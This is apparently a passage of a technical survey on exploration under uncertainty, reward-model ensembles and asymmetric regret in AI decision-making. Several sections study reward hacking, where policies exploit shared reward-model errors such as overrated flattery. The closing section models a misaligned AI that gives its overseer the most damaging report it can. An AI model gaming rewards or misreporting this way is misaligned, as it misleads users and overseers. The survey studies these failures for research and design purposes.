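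Over a short horizon, the lower-bound rule is usually better. With one round left, the upper-bound rule may pick an untried action, and there will be no later round in which to use the result. Over a long horizon, the lower-bound rule can keep choosing a well-documented action forever and never find a better one. Once the number of new rounds, $T$, far exceeds the number of old observations, worst-case regret against the best action grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ for the upper-bound rule with $K$ actions, and as $T/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ for the lower-bound rule, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of old observations of any action. With 20 actions, $n_{\min} = 4$ and 10,000 rounds, these are about 450 and 5,000. If the old data cover all actions evenly, the upper-bound rule does at least as well at every horizon.

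Their algorithm moves between the two rules by keeping an exploration budget. Let $\ell$ be the highest lower bound that the old data give any action, and let $\beta$ measure the average uncertainty in those data. The algorithm sets a benchmark $\gamma = \ell - \alpha\beta$, slightly below what the cautious choice is sure to earn. Before each round it takes the action $u$ with the highest upper bound and computes

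$$B = \sum_{\text{past trials}} \big(\underline{\mu}_{a} - \gamma\big) + \big(\underline{\mu}_{u} - \gamma\big) + \big(\text{cautious rounds so far} + \text{rounds left}\big)\,\alpha\beta,$$

where $\underline{\mu}_a$ is the current lower bound for action $a$. If $B$ is positive it tries $u$, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest lower bound. Each cautious round earns $\alpha\beta$, and the algorithm may spend in advance what the remaining rounds would earn.

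For example, let $\ell = 0.50$ and $\alpha\beta = 0.05$, and consider an untried action whose lower bound stays at 0. Each trial uses up 0.45 and forgoes the 0.05 that a cautious round would have earned. The algorithm can make no trials over 10 rounds, 9 over 100 and 99 over 1,000. If the action turns out well, its lower bound rises above 0.45 and further trials no longer use anything up.

Sentenac and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm is given the horizon in advance, its total shortfall against the old policy after $t$ rounds is, with high probability, at most $(1+\alpha)\beta t$. Its regret against the best action is at most about the upper-bound rule's regret bound, plus a term proportional to $K/(\alpha\beta)$ that grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the lower-bound rule, and raising $\alpha$ moves the algorithm towards the upper-bound rule.

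In one experiment, 10 of 20 actions had 200 old observations each and an approval rate of 0.5, and the other 10 had no observations and a rate of 0.25. The lower-bound rule did best over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. The experimenters then raised the rate of one untried action to 0.75. The lower-bound rule still did best over 200 rounds, because the upper-bound rule had to try ten unknown actions, but over 2,000 rounds the upper-bound rule clearly did better. The new algorithm generally came between the two, and in the last case it never switched to the cautious choice. Its guarantee against the old policy explains little of this, because with the settings for 2,000 rounds it allows a shortfall of about 0.51 per round, which is more than the old policy earned.

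A second experiment used records of mobile advertisements. The old data came from a model that chose which ads to show, and the learner had to pick among that model and several newer ones. Held-out old data were badly misleading because they contained only ads that the old model had chosen. On those data, the old model had the highest prediction error, 0.666, and one of the newer models had the lowest, 0.566. On a representative sample, the old model's error was 0.394 and that newer model's was 0.640. When one new model was truly better, the lower-bound rule performed best over 3,000 rounds and the upper-bound rule performed best over 300,000. The budget algorithm came close to the best rule each time.

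Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to actions described by features, so that a trial of one action also gives information about similar ones. Their version explores only when earlier rounds have built up enough margin to cover the possible loss, rather than relying on later rounds to make up for it. With 100 actions and old data on only 10 inferior ones, it behaved much like the lower-bound rule over 1,000 rounds but explored successfully over 8,000. They leave open what happens when the old data were collected under different conditions, which is often the case.

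### Matching actions to the chance that they are best

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes Thompson sampling instead of either bound. The agent draws one possible world from its beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates its beliefs on the result. Its chance of taking each action therefore equals the probability it assigns to that action being best. An agent that gives the new action a 30 per cent chance of being worth +6 has a 30 per cent chance of trying it in each round until it learns the action's value.

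For tasks with a linear structure, they prove that regret, averaged over the agent's beliefs, is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{N/C + T} - \sqrt{N/C},$$

where $N$ is the size of the old dataset, $C$ measures how poorly it covers good policies and $T$ is the number of new steps. With $N/C = 10{,}000$, this expression is 0.5 after 100 steps and 905 after a million. Without old data it would be 10 and 1,000. The agent thus starts almost as safely as a pessimist and later learns as fast as an optimist. But the average is only as good as the beliefs behind it. Hu and colleagues accept this because they think that no rule can resolve the dilemma in the worst case, where a rarely tried action may be either excellent or terrible.

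In a simple test with actions that give a reward of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling matched the lower-bound rule early and the upper-bound rule later. An agent that shifted gradually from pessimism to optimism on a fixed schedule did badly whatever the schedule. That result isn't evidence against the budget algorithm, which appeared a year later and switches according to results.

For larger tasks, Hu and colleagues train several agents on random parts of the old data, then choose among them at each step, favouring those with higher estimated rewards. They train each agent pessimistically because plain posterior sampling can perform poorly offline. Over 21 simulated robot tasks, 200,000 steps of new experience raised their method's total score by 698 points, compared with 392 for the next-best method that also started from a pre-trained policy. About 70 per cent of that lead came from three tasks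 whose old data recorded random behaviour, where the starting policy was poor and there was little to lose by exploring.

Thompson sampling does not protect against lock-in. If the chance of +6 is 10 per cent, trying the irreversible action at the start would lose 300 on average. But the agent draws a new sample every round, so it has a 65 per cent chance of trying the action within 10 rounds and is almost certain to have tried it by round 100.

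### When exploring can destroy the agent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which, so no rule can do better than guessing. Any useful guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge of what is safe, or that it can get outside help.

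Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about agents that are sure to learn, meaning that their value approaches the best achievable from their current position in every environment a computer program could simulate. Suppose such an agent keeps meeting a certain kind of situation but carries out some plan there only nine times. Another possible environment behaves identically until the tenth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it acts the same way and misses the reward, which contradicts the assumption that it is sure to learn. The agent must therefore keep trying every plan in every recurring situation forever.

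Some of those plans may be fatal. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for losing every recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

The proof assumes that nobody restarts the agent and that the agent's value cannot approach the maximum in the true environment. The known agents with this guarantee try everything even without the second assumption. The most demanding condition is the guarantee itself, which covers every computable environment and an unlimited lifetime. A developer who needs good performance only in a narrower range of conditions can give up the guarantee.

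Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that stops seeking feedback that could correct it. One action always gives a reward of ½. A second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent discounts rewards by 10 per cent for each later step. At the start, testing the second action is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the second action will always give 0, and another test is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops testing, so it won't find out if the action later starts to give 1.

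Deferring to a mentor can make exploration safer, but a mentor may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent can only act or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can lead to a loss of any size. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in familiar situations and that the value of acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The paper's cautious algorithm acts only within a limited distance of familiar situations and abstains wherever the evidence already shows harm. Its average regret per round falls to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution, though learning becomes very slow if many features matter.

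Caution cannot help if every situation is far from the familiar ones. Suppose the agent faces 100 rounds in which acting is worth either 1 or −99. The agent could lose 99 by trying once, or miss out on 100 by never trying. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Some designs avoid a single choice between optimism and pessimism by estimating reward and harm separately. The agent maximises an optimistic estimate of reward over the policies that satisfy a safety limit even under a pessimistic estimate of their cost:

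$$\max_\pi\; \overline{V}_{\text{reward}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{V}_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \le \tau.$$

Both bars mark upper bounds. If the limit $\tau$ is 0.10 and a policy's estimated cost is 0.05 with a margin of 0.08, the upper bound is 0.13 and the agent may not use the policy, however promising it looks. When more data shrink the margin to 0.03, the bound falls to 0.08 and the agent may use the policy.

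At first the margins may be so wide that no policy passes, so *DOPE* (2021) uses a known safe policy for the first episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does the same. If its agent knows a policy whose cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$, it can stay within the limit in every episode with high probability, while its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The main term in the regret bound is divided by $\tau - c_0$, so halving this gap doubles the term.

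An agent that knows only that such a policy exists, and what it costs, can still keep total violations below a fixed amount. But Liu and colleagues let very safe episodes offset unsafe ones when they add up violations, which makes little sense for permanent damage. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) does not allow this offsetting, and it includes an opponent that can interfere with the agent's surroundings. The agent's average violation per episode approaches zero, though the total can keep growing.

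*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety check at every step. Before taking an exploratory action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then hands over to a safe policy. If the total would exceed the budget, the safe policy takes over instead. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred 6, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with a cost of 5. The agent plans its exploration in a learned simulator, where each run ends when the safe policy would take over, so it learns to look for rewarding paths that don't trigger the handover. In simulations and on a real robot, the method was safer and earned more reward than its competitors.

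The guarantee requires a policy that is safe under every model the agent initially finds plausible, an accurate measure of the model's uncertainty, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and a reset after each episode. It limits only expected cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 100 adds only 0.1 to the expected cost, so an agent can stay within its limit while occasionally causing serious damage.

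### Sandboxes, releases and rollback

Optimism suits training in a sandbox, as it suits preference learning, but only if trials there show what would happen outside. Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and a sandbox detects nine out of ten bad changes and passes every good one. A change that passes then has a 9 per cent chance of being bad. Plaut and colleagues argue that training where mistakes are recoverable is not enough for general agents, because they will meet new situations after deployment.

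Releasing a fixed model is closer to offline learning, since the model will repeat the same mistake until someone replaces it. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can treat each version as a long trial and correct the next one. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so the 400-point case applies. Being unable to recall them strengthens the argument for using lower bounds to choose the final policy. The developer still needs data that represent actual use, as the advertising experiment showed.

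With monitoring and rollback, the loss from a bad trial depends on how long the damage lasts. If staff take 20 rounds to notice a bad change and reverse it, the possible loss is 80, and the trial is justified only if the chance of +6 is above about 12 per cent. Limiting the trial to 5 per cent of cases reduces the loss over those 20 rounds to 4. If the change is good, delaying full adoption loses 114, still far less than never adopting it would lose.

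Restoring an earlier model does not restore a deleted file or recall an email, so a deployed agent needs different rules for different actions. For example, it can be optimistic when drafting a message and pessimistic when sending it. The designs with safety limits fit this division, but their guarantees hold only if each episode starts fresh, and a corrupted database carries over to the next task. A developer can provide a fresh start by backing up the database before each risky change. This reduces the possible loss from 400 to 4 plus the cost of the backup, provided that someone notices the damage before a new backup replaces the good one.

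## Whether the uncertainty estimate covers the errors that matter

The positions also differ on whether anyone can measure the uncertainty in a reward. Every adjusted rule needs an interval for each action's value, and the rule's guarantee holds only if the interval contains the true value. For example, if the lower bound for the policy that pessimism chooses is 0.3 too high, that policy can lose 0.3 more than the guarantee allows.

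Many methods rely on this condition without stating it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes it as an explicit assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat R - R^*|\,\big] \;\le\; f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h),$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward, $R^*$ the true one, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement among models and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among raters. The function $f$ rises with both. The assumption is useful only if errors are small wherever the models and the raters agree.

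More ratings can narrow the interval around the wrong value. Suppose raters approve 60 per cent of a chatbot's flattering answers, but only 52 per cent of those answers help the user. With a margin of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ ratings, the interval after 100 ratings is 0.50 to 0.70, which contains the true value of 0.52. After 10,000 ratings it is 0.59 to 0.61, which excludes the true value because the margin covers sampling error but not the raters' bias.

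### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even unbiased raters can leave the reward ambiguous. Adding a constant to every answer's score is harmless for a chatbot, but it can matter when an agent decides how long a task lasts. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it leaves a maze. Adding 2 per step makes the reward +1, which changes the robot's best policy from leaving as fast as possible to never leaving. Raters who compare clips of equal length would make the same choices under both rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) lists this as one of three ways such comparisons can fail to identify the best policy.

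Rewards can also differ by *potential shaping*, the best-known case in the catalogue that Skalse and colleagues compiled. It gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent receives a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run the payments cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting point. If all runs start with the same $\Phi$, every total shifts equally and no comparison changes.

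| Change to the reward | Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Best behaviour in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, with equal $\Phi$ at every start | Same | Same |
| Doubling every reward | Different | Same |
| Moving reward between two possible results of an action, with the average unchanged | Different | Same |
| Changing the reward for events that cannot happen | Same | Same |

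Doubling the reward changes the comparisons only because raters make mistakes. They make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two runs is larger, so their error rate indicates the scale of the reward. If raters were perfectly consistent, their comparisons would show only how the runs rank.

The last column applies only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent learns from an expert who sometimes installs an update and sometimes leaves the system alone. Leaving it alone is worth 0, and installing succeeds half the time. One reward gives +4 for success and −2 for failure, and another gives +1 either way. Both average +1, so demonstrations by an expert who responds to average reward can't show which is correct. On a new system where installing succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, it is worth $0.1(4) + 0.9(-2) = -1.4$ under the first reward and still +1 under the second.

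Other rewards fit the demonstrations just as well. For example, +101 for success and −99 for failure also average +1 on the old system, but they average −79 on the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, data that depend only on average rewards are consistent with any expected reward there. Comparing a successful installation with a failed one would distinguish between these rewards, which is a reason to combine different kinds of data.

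### Choosing from everything that fits

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the existing methods for cases where no further data are available into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any reward that fits the demonstrations, which works if that reward happens to be the true one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over all the rewards that fit. Average-case methods minimise the average regret under some weighting of those rewards.

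They consider the first group too optimistic and the second potentially too cautious. The worst-case calculation is also hard. The set of fitting rewards has no natural limits, so every policy's largest regret is infinite until someone imposes limits, and it isn't clear what bias those limits introduce.

Their own method minimises average regret. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward, or *centroid*. The method is therefore the greedy rule with a particular prior. A common prior gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, but they show that it makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their replacement prior makes the policies equally likely.

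A prior without such a bias can still lead to a strange choice. In the update example, let $s$ be the reward for success, so the reward for failure must be $2 - s$. On the new system, installing is worth $1.8 - 0.8s$. If both rewards must lie between −10 and +10, this value ranges from −6.2 to 8.2. With equal weight on every possible $s$, the average is +1 and the agent installs the update. But in half of these cases failure has a higher reward than success, which any user could have ruled out. Without those cases, the value of installing ranges from −6.2 to 1 with an average of −2.6, and the agent leaves the system alone.

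In their earlier paper on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli favour choosing by the worst case and also use it as a diagnostic. They define the *uninformativeness* of the data as the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. In the update example, if the agent can randomise, this loss is 3.5 points for the wider range and 0.9 for the narrower one. A developer who can tolerate a loss of at most 1 point should not deploy on the wider range without more information.

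Demonstrations from several people can narrow the set of possible rewards, even if none of them is an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, 2026) assigns each demonstrator a declared level of suboptimality, keeps only the rewards under which that level is possible, and intersects the resulting sets, so adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. One of the paper's guarantees requires demonstrations with enough coverage, but no near-optimal demonstrator. However, if a developer overstates someone's skill, the intersection can exclude the true reward, and its small size can give false reassurance.

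### When the reward models agree and are wrong

Developers of language models often base their uncertainty interval on how much several reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the variance across ten models averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmarks (a standard deviation of about 2 points). All ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights each, so the variance doesn't include any error in the shared network.

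The experimenters then penalised movement away from the reference policy more heavily where the variance was high, and trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 without it. For GPT-2, the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy fell from 29 to 5 per cent, with no significant change in average reward. The risk also fell in six experiments with larger models, in one case from 36 to 7 per cent. But in those six experiments a language model supplied the intervals, and the experimenters defined the true reward as the midpoint of each interval, so the intervals were guaranteed to contain it. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate reward model to define the true reward.

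In an older study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked directly for errors that reward models share. They trained 25 models for each task and model size, using five pre-training runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. On familiar data, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time in two of the three tasks.

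Averaging five models helped, especially when their pre-training differed. In one summarisation test, the answers chosen by a single model beat the reference policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. Answers chosen by an ensemble did so 87.3 per cent of the time when its members shared pre-training and 90 per cent when they did not.

Some errors persisted in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, and became short and vague when it rewarded factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but understate it far from the training data, where all the models can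 extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how disagreement can mislead. Suppose $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

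As the errors become more alike, the first quantity rises and the second falls. The table uses five models with $\sigma = 1$. Its last column assumes normally distributed errors and a pessimistic margin of twice the typical spread among the models.

| Correlation | Disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Chance that the mean is too high by more than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.003% |
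| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 34% |

The margin is wider than necessary when the models' errors are independent and far too narrow when they are strongly correlated. Adding models hardly helps in the second case, since a hundred models with an error correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones.

The scores also don't determine which row applies. Five models that all rate flattery 2 points too high produce the same scores as five accurate models would if flattery were really worth 2 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without an added assumption. This is another instance of partial identification, and the remedy is again a different kind of evidence.

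One stronger judge is not enough to identify errors that all the models share, because the judge's own random errors look exactly the same. Two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. An automatic checker and a separate language model would be more likely to meet this condition than two closely related language models.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

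A useful interval should at least widen when the input is unfamiliar. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Their uncertainty score measures how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. It averaged 0.031 on ordinary chat and between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese.

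The score therefore responds to novelty, but a rise of 48 per cent could still be far too small. A test of coverage would count how often the intervals contain the true reward. Sun and colleagues do report one measure of calibration, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50 per cent would score 0.69. On a set of hard chat comparisons, the new model was right 50 per cent of the time and scored 1.02. An ensemble of five ordinary models scored 1.03 and a single one 1.04, so all three did worse than a model that always gave 50 per cent.

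Another of their experiments reversed some of the training labels. Uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached one half, then fell. With most labels reversed, the model became confident in the wrong preferences. Consistent bias in human raters would have the same effect, because the model has no evidence against it.

Sun and colleagues also used their uncertainty score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With this penalty, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training steps, compared with about 1,500 for an ordinary reward model. The five-model ensemble delayed it only slightly. They judged the results with a reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data, so the test could miss errors common to both halves.

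### When the minimum finds a good answer and when it does not

A set of rewards may not support a pessimistic choice even if it certainly contains the true reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that samples several answers and must return a good one. Each answer is either good (1) or bad (0), the true reward belongs to a known class, and the reference policy gives a good answer with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is 10 per cent, 47 samples contain a good answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

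In one example, the possible answers to each prompt have a fixed order, and every answer up to some unknown limit is good. The answers could be bug fixes, numbered from the most cautious to the most sweeping. Suppose the sample for a new prompt contains only fixes 3 and 7. At least one of them is good, so the limit is 3 or more. Fix 3 is therefore good under every reward function that is still possible, while fix 7 is bad if the limit is between 3 and 6. The minimum reward is 1 for fix 3 and 0 for fix 7, so pessimism chooses fix 3, which is certain to be good.

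The order of the steps matters here. A system that learned a good-or-bad label for every answer before looking at the sample could be wrong about half the time on new prompts, because the training data doesn't reveal those prompts' limits. A graded score that ranked cautious fixes higher would also work in this example. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how much graded scores help in general.

In a second example, each prompt has two possible answers. For every prompt but one, the first answer is good and the second may or may not be. For the one unknown exception, the second is good and the first may or may not be. If a new prompt's sample contains both answers, either might be bad. The minimum reward is 0 for both, so pessimism gives no reason to choose one over the other.

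The table lists the rewards still possible in each example, with the first answer's value before the second's. For the bug fixes, the first answer is fix 3.

| Example | Possible rewards | Minimum | Maximum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered fixes | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Unknown exception | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Optimism cannot choose in either example, and both pessimism and minimax regret fail in the second. If the system can randomise, maximin and minimax regret both recommend a coin toss, which guarantees success only half the time. Always returning the first answer would fail on at most one prompt, but the list of possible rewards leaves out how rare that exception is. If the exception were equally likely to be any of 1,000 prompts, the first answer would be good with at least 99.9 per cent probability, and maximising expected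 value would select it.

Hanneke and colleagues offer a method that handles both examples. The system learns to pick the good answer from a pair of one good and one bad. It then compares every pair in the sample and returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose the sample has three good answers and four bad ones, and the system judges every mixed pair correctly. Each good answer beats all four bad ones, while a bad answer can beat at most the other three bad ones, so the winner is good.

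One theorem states that learning is possible exactly when a quantity called the *alignment dimension* is finite. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class of rewards allows every combination of winners. The theorem assumes labels without errors, so it solves the problem of ambiguity but not of biased raters.

### Acting without a reliable interval

A defender of pessimism can widen the margin, but the width needed depends on the correlation between the models' errors, which can't be estimated from the scores. In the example with five models, a margin of two standard deviations of the mean's error equals the typical spread of the scores when the errors are independent, and is 4.6 times the spread when the correlation is 0.8. The alternative is to limit distance from a trusted policy. The bound of Huang and colleagues for best-of-N sampling uses the reward model's average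 error on the reference policy's answers. Developers can measure this error with fresh ratings, and the measurement includes errors that all the models share, provided the raters don't share them too. However, limiting distance means that the system gives up good answers far from the reference policy.

Optimists expect new feedback to correct a bad uncertainty interval. This works only if the system collects feedback on the answers where the interval is wrong, and a bonus for disagreement between reward models directs raters away from errors the models share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

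*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) compares other ways to sample answers when looking for a judge's errors. Samples from the original model miss rare answers that the judge overrates. Samples from a model optimised against the judge include those answers but miss typical ones that the judge underrates, because optimisation has made the model less likely to give them. The paper recommends sampling from the optimised model with extra weight on the answers it rarely gives, which finds both kinds of error in the paper's two test settings.

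Someone who favours the greedy rule would ignore an unreliable interval and improve the estimate instead. If earlier audits found that reward models overrate lists by 1 point on average, a Bayesian would subtract 1 point from every list's score. This corrects shared errors as well as individual ones, but only the kinds of error that someone has already found.

Minimax regret can start from bounds wide enough to be believable, but its guarantee is then weaker. If a new action might be worth anywhere from 100 less to 100 more than the fallback, the rule uses it in half of all cases and guarantees only that the average regret will not exceed 50.

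## How much worse a harm is than a missed benefit

The third question dividing these positions is about values. Two developers can agree that a new action is worth between −4 and +6, and on whether a mistake would be permanent, yet disagree about whether losing 4 is worse than missing 6. Minimax regret counts a point of harm and a point of missed benefit equally. Maximin ignores missed benefits whenever the fallback is certain. Many people would choose a rule between these two, and they need a way to specify how much more weight it gives to harms than to missed benefits.

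### Weighting the two kinds of regret

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, separates the regret from adopting something harmful from the regret of rejecting something good, and lets a planner weight them differently. Suppose a trial gives an estimate $Y$ of a new treatment's advantage, normally distributed around the true advantage $\theta$ with standard error $\sigma$. The planner adopts the treatment if $Y$ is above a cutoff $T$, and chooses $T$ to solve

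$$\min_T \max\Big\{\, K \cdot \max_{\theta \le 0}\, |\theta|\,P(Y > T),\;\; \max_{\theta > 0}\, \theta\,P(Y \le T) \Big\}.$$

The *harm weight* $K$ is the number of units of missed benefit that count as much as one unit of harm. The cutoff rises with $K$. At $K = 1$ it is zero, so the planner adopts whatever did better in the trial.

Any significance test also has a cutoff, so we can solve the formula for the value of $K$ that would justify the test. Opocher reports that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level corresponds to a $K$ of about 102, and one at the 1 per cent level to about 970. The table adds two smaller values of $K$ for comparison and gives expected losses in standard errors.

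| $K$ | Cutoff (standard errors) | Test level | Largest expected loss from harm | Largest expected loss from missed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.001 | 1.26 |

Even a planner who thinks harm is ten times as bad as missed benefit should accept evidence well short of the usual 5 per cent standard. In this model, researchers who apply that standard are judging that one unit of harm outweighs about a hundred units of benefit, even if they believe they are only being careful about the evidence.

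The figure of 102 is higher than a simple count of errors would suggest. Tetenov (2017) notes in the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* that if every wrong adoption lost $K$ points and every wrong rejection lost 1, whatever the size of the effect, a 5 per cent test would correspond to $K = 19$. But most of the harmful treatments that pass such a test are only slightly harmful. The expected loss from harm is largest when the treatment is 0.4 standard errors worse than the old one, and such a treatment passes only 2 per cent of the time. The expected loss from missed benefit is largest when the treatment is about 1.5 standard errors better, and the test rejects such a treatment 57 per cent of the time.

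### Is the convention justified?

Manski's objection to the unequal error rates in these tests also applies to the implied $K$. A planner might have good reasons for a high $K$ in a particular case, but the convention uses the same error rates for a skin cream and a heart operation.

Manski illustrates the consequences with an early COVID-19 trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 more. Because it included zero, the investigators concluded that the drugs had no benefit. The estimate was about one standard error in the drugs' favour, so a planner who considered only deaths and used Tetenov's rule would have given the drugs unless $K$ was above about 15. Larger trials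 later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so rejecting them did no harm, but nobody could have known that from the first trial.

Tetenov defends strict tests differently, arguing that they discourage bad proposals. A drug company pays for a trial before it knows the result, and it often knows more about the drug than the regulator does. If a trial costs $c$ and approval is worth $b$, a company with a useless drug won't run a trial when its chance of approval is below $c/b$. For a representative drug, Tetenov puts these amounts at \$119 million and \$802 million, which gives a test level of 14.9 per cent. For a drug with sales in the top tenth, the level is 2.7 per cent.

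This is a good argument for strictness where the proposer pays for the test and profits from approval, but it doesn't support one fixed level for every case. It also works badly for an AI agent that can generate and test thousands of changes almost for free. As $c$ approaches zero, so does the level needed to deter bad proposals, and the regulator would have to reject nearly everything.

### A weighted share

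Tetenov's calculation concerns random error in a trial. When the data leave only bounds, the same weight can enter the formula for dividing cases between the fallback and the new action. The following extension is derived here and doesn't come from Tetenov or Manski. If the new action is worth between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$ and the system uses it in a share $p$ of cases, the balancing step becomes

$$U(1-p) = K|L|\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{U}{U + K|L|}.$$

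For a range of −4 to +6, the share falls from 60 per cent at $K = 1$ to 13 per cent at $K = 10$ and about 1.4 per cent at $K = 102$. As $K$ grows without limit, the share goes to zero, which is the maximin result. A system that can't mix compares a weighted regret of $4K$ from acting with a regret of 6 from holding back, so it switches to the fallback once $K$ exceeds 1.5. A modest disagreement about values can therefore reverse a single decision.

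If −4 already measures how bad the outcome is, applying $K$ counts the harm twice. $K$ is useful only when the scale measures something else, such as minutes saved or rating points. Someone then has to judge how much outcomes measured in those units matter, and writing down $K$ makes that judgement visible. Choosing the penalty $L$ for the Golden Handcuffs agent involves a similar judgement.

It also matters whether $K$ applies to the average effect or to each person's effect. A change with an average effect of +1 might help everyone by 1, or help half of users by 6 and harm the other half by 4. If each person's loss counts ten times, the second case is worth −17 on average. A trial in which each user tries only one version can't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't show how the same person would have fared with the other version. A planner who weights individual harms can therefore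 only partially identify the change's value, even with a perfect trial.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Caution can also mean limiting an AI system's influence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a designer who must decide which patients to treat and can consult an AI that is either fully aligned or fully misaligned. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients would.

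The designer controls which further attributes of the patients the AI can see, and knows how common each attribute is but not how it relates to benefit. The AI reports that relationship, and the designer treats patients whose reported chance of benefit is at least one half. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned AI gives the most damaging report consistent with what the designer already knows.

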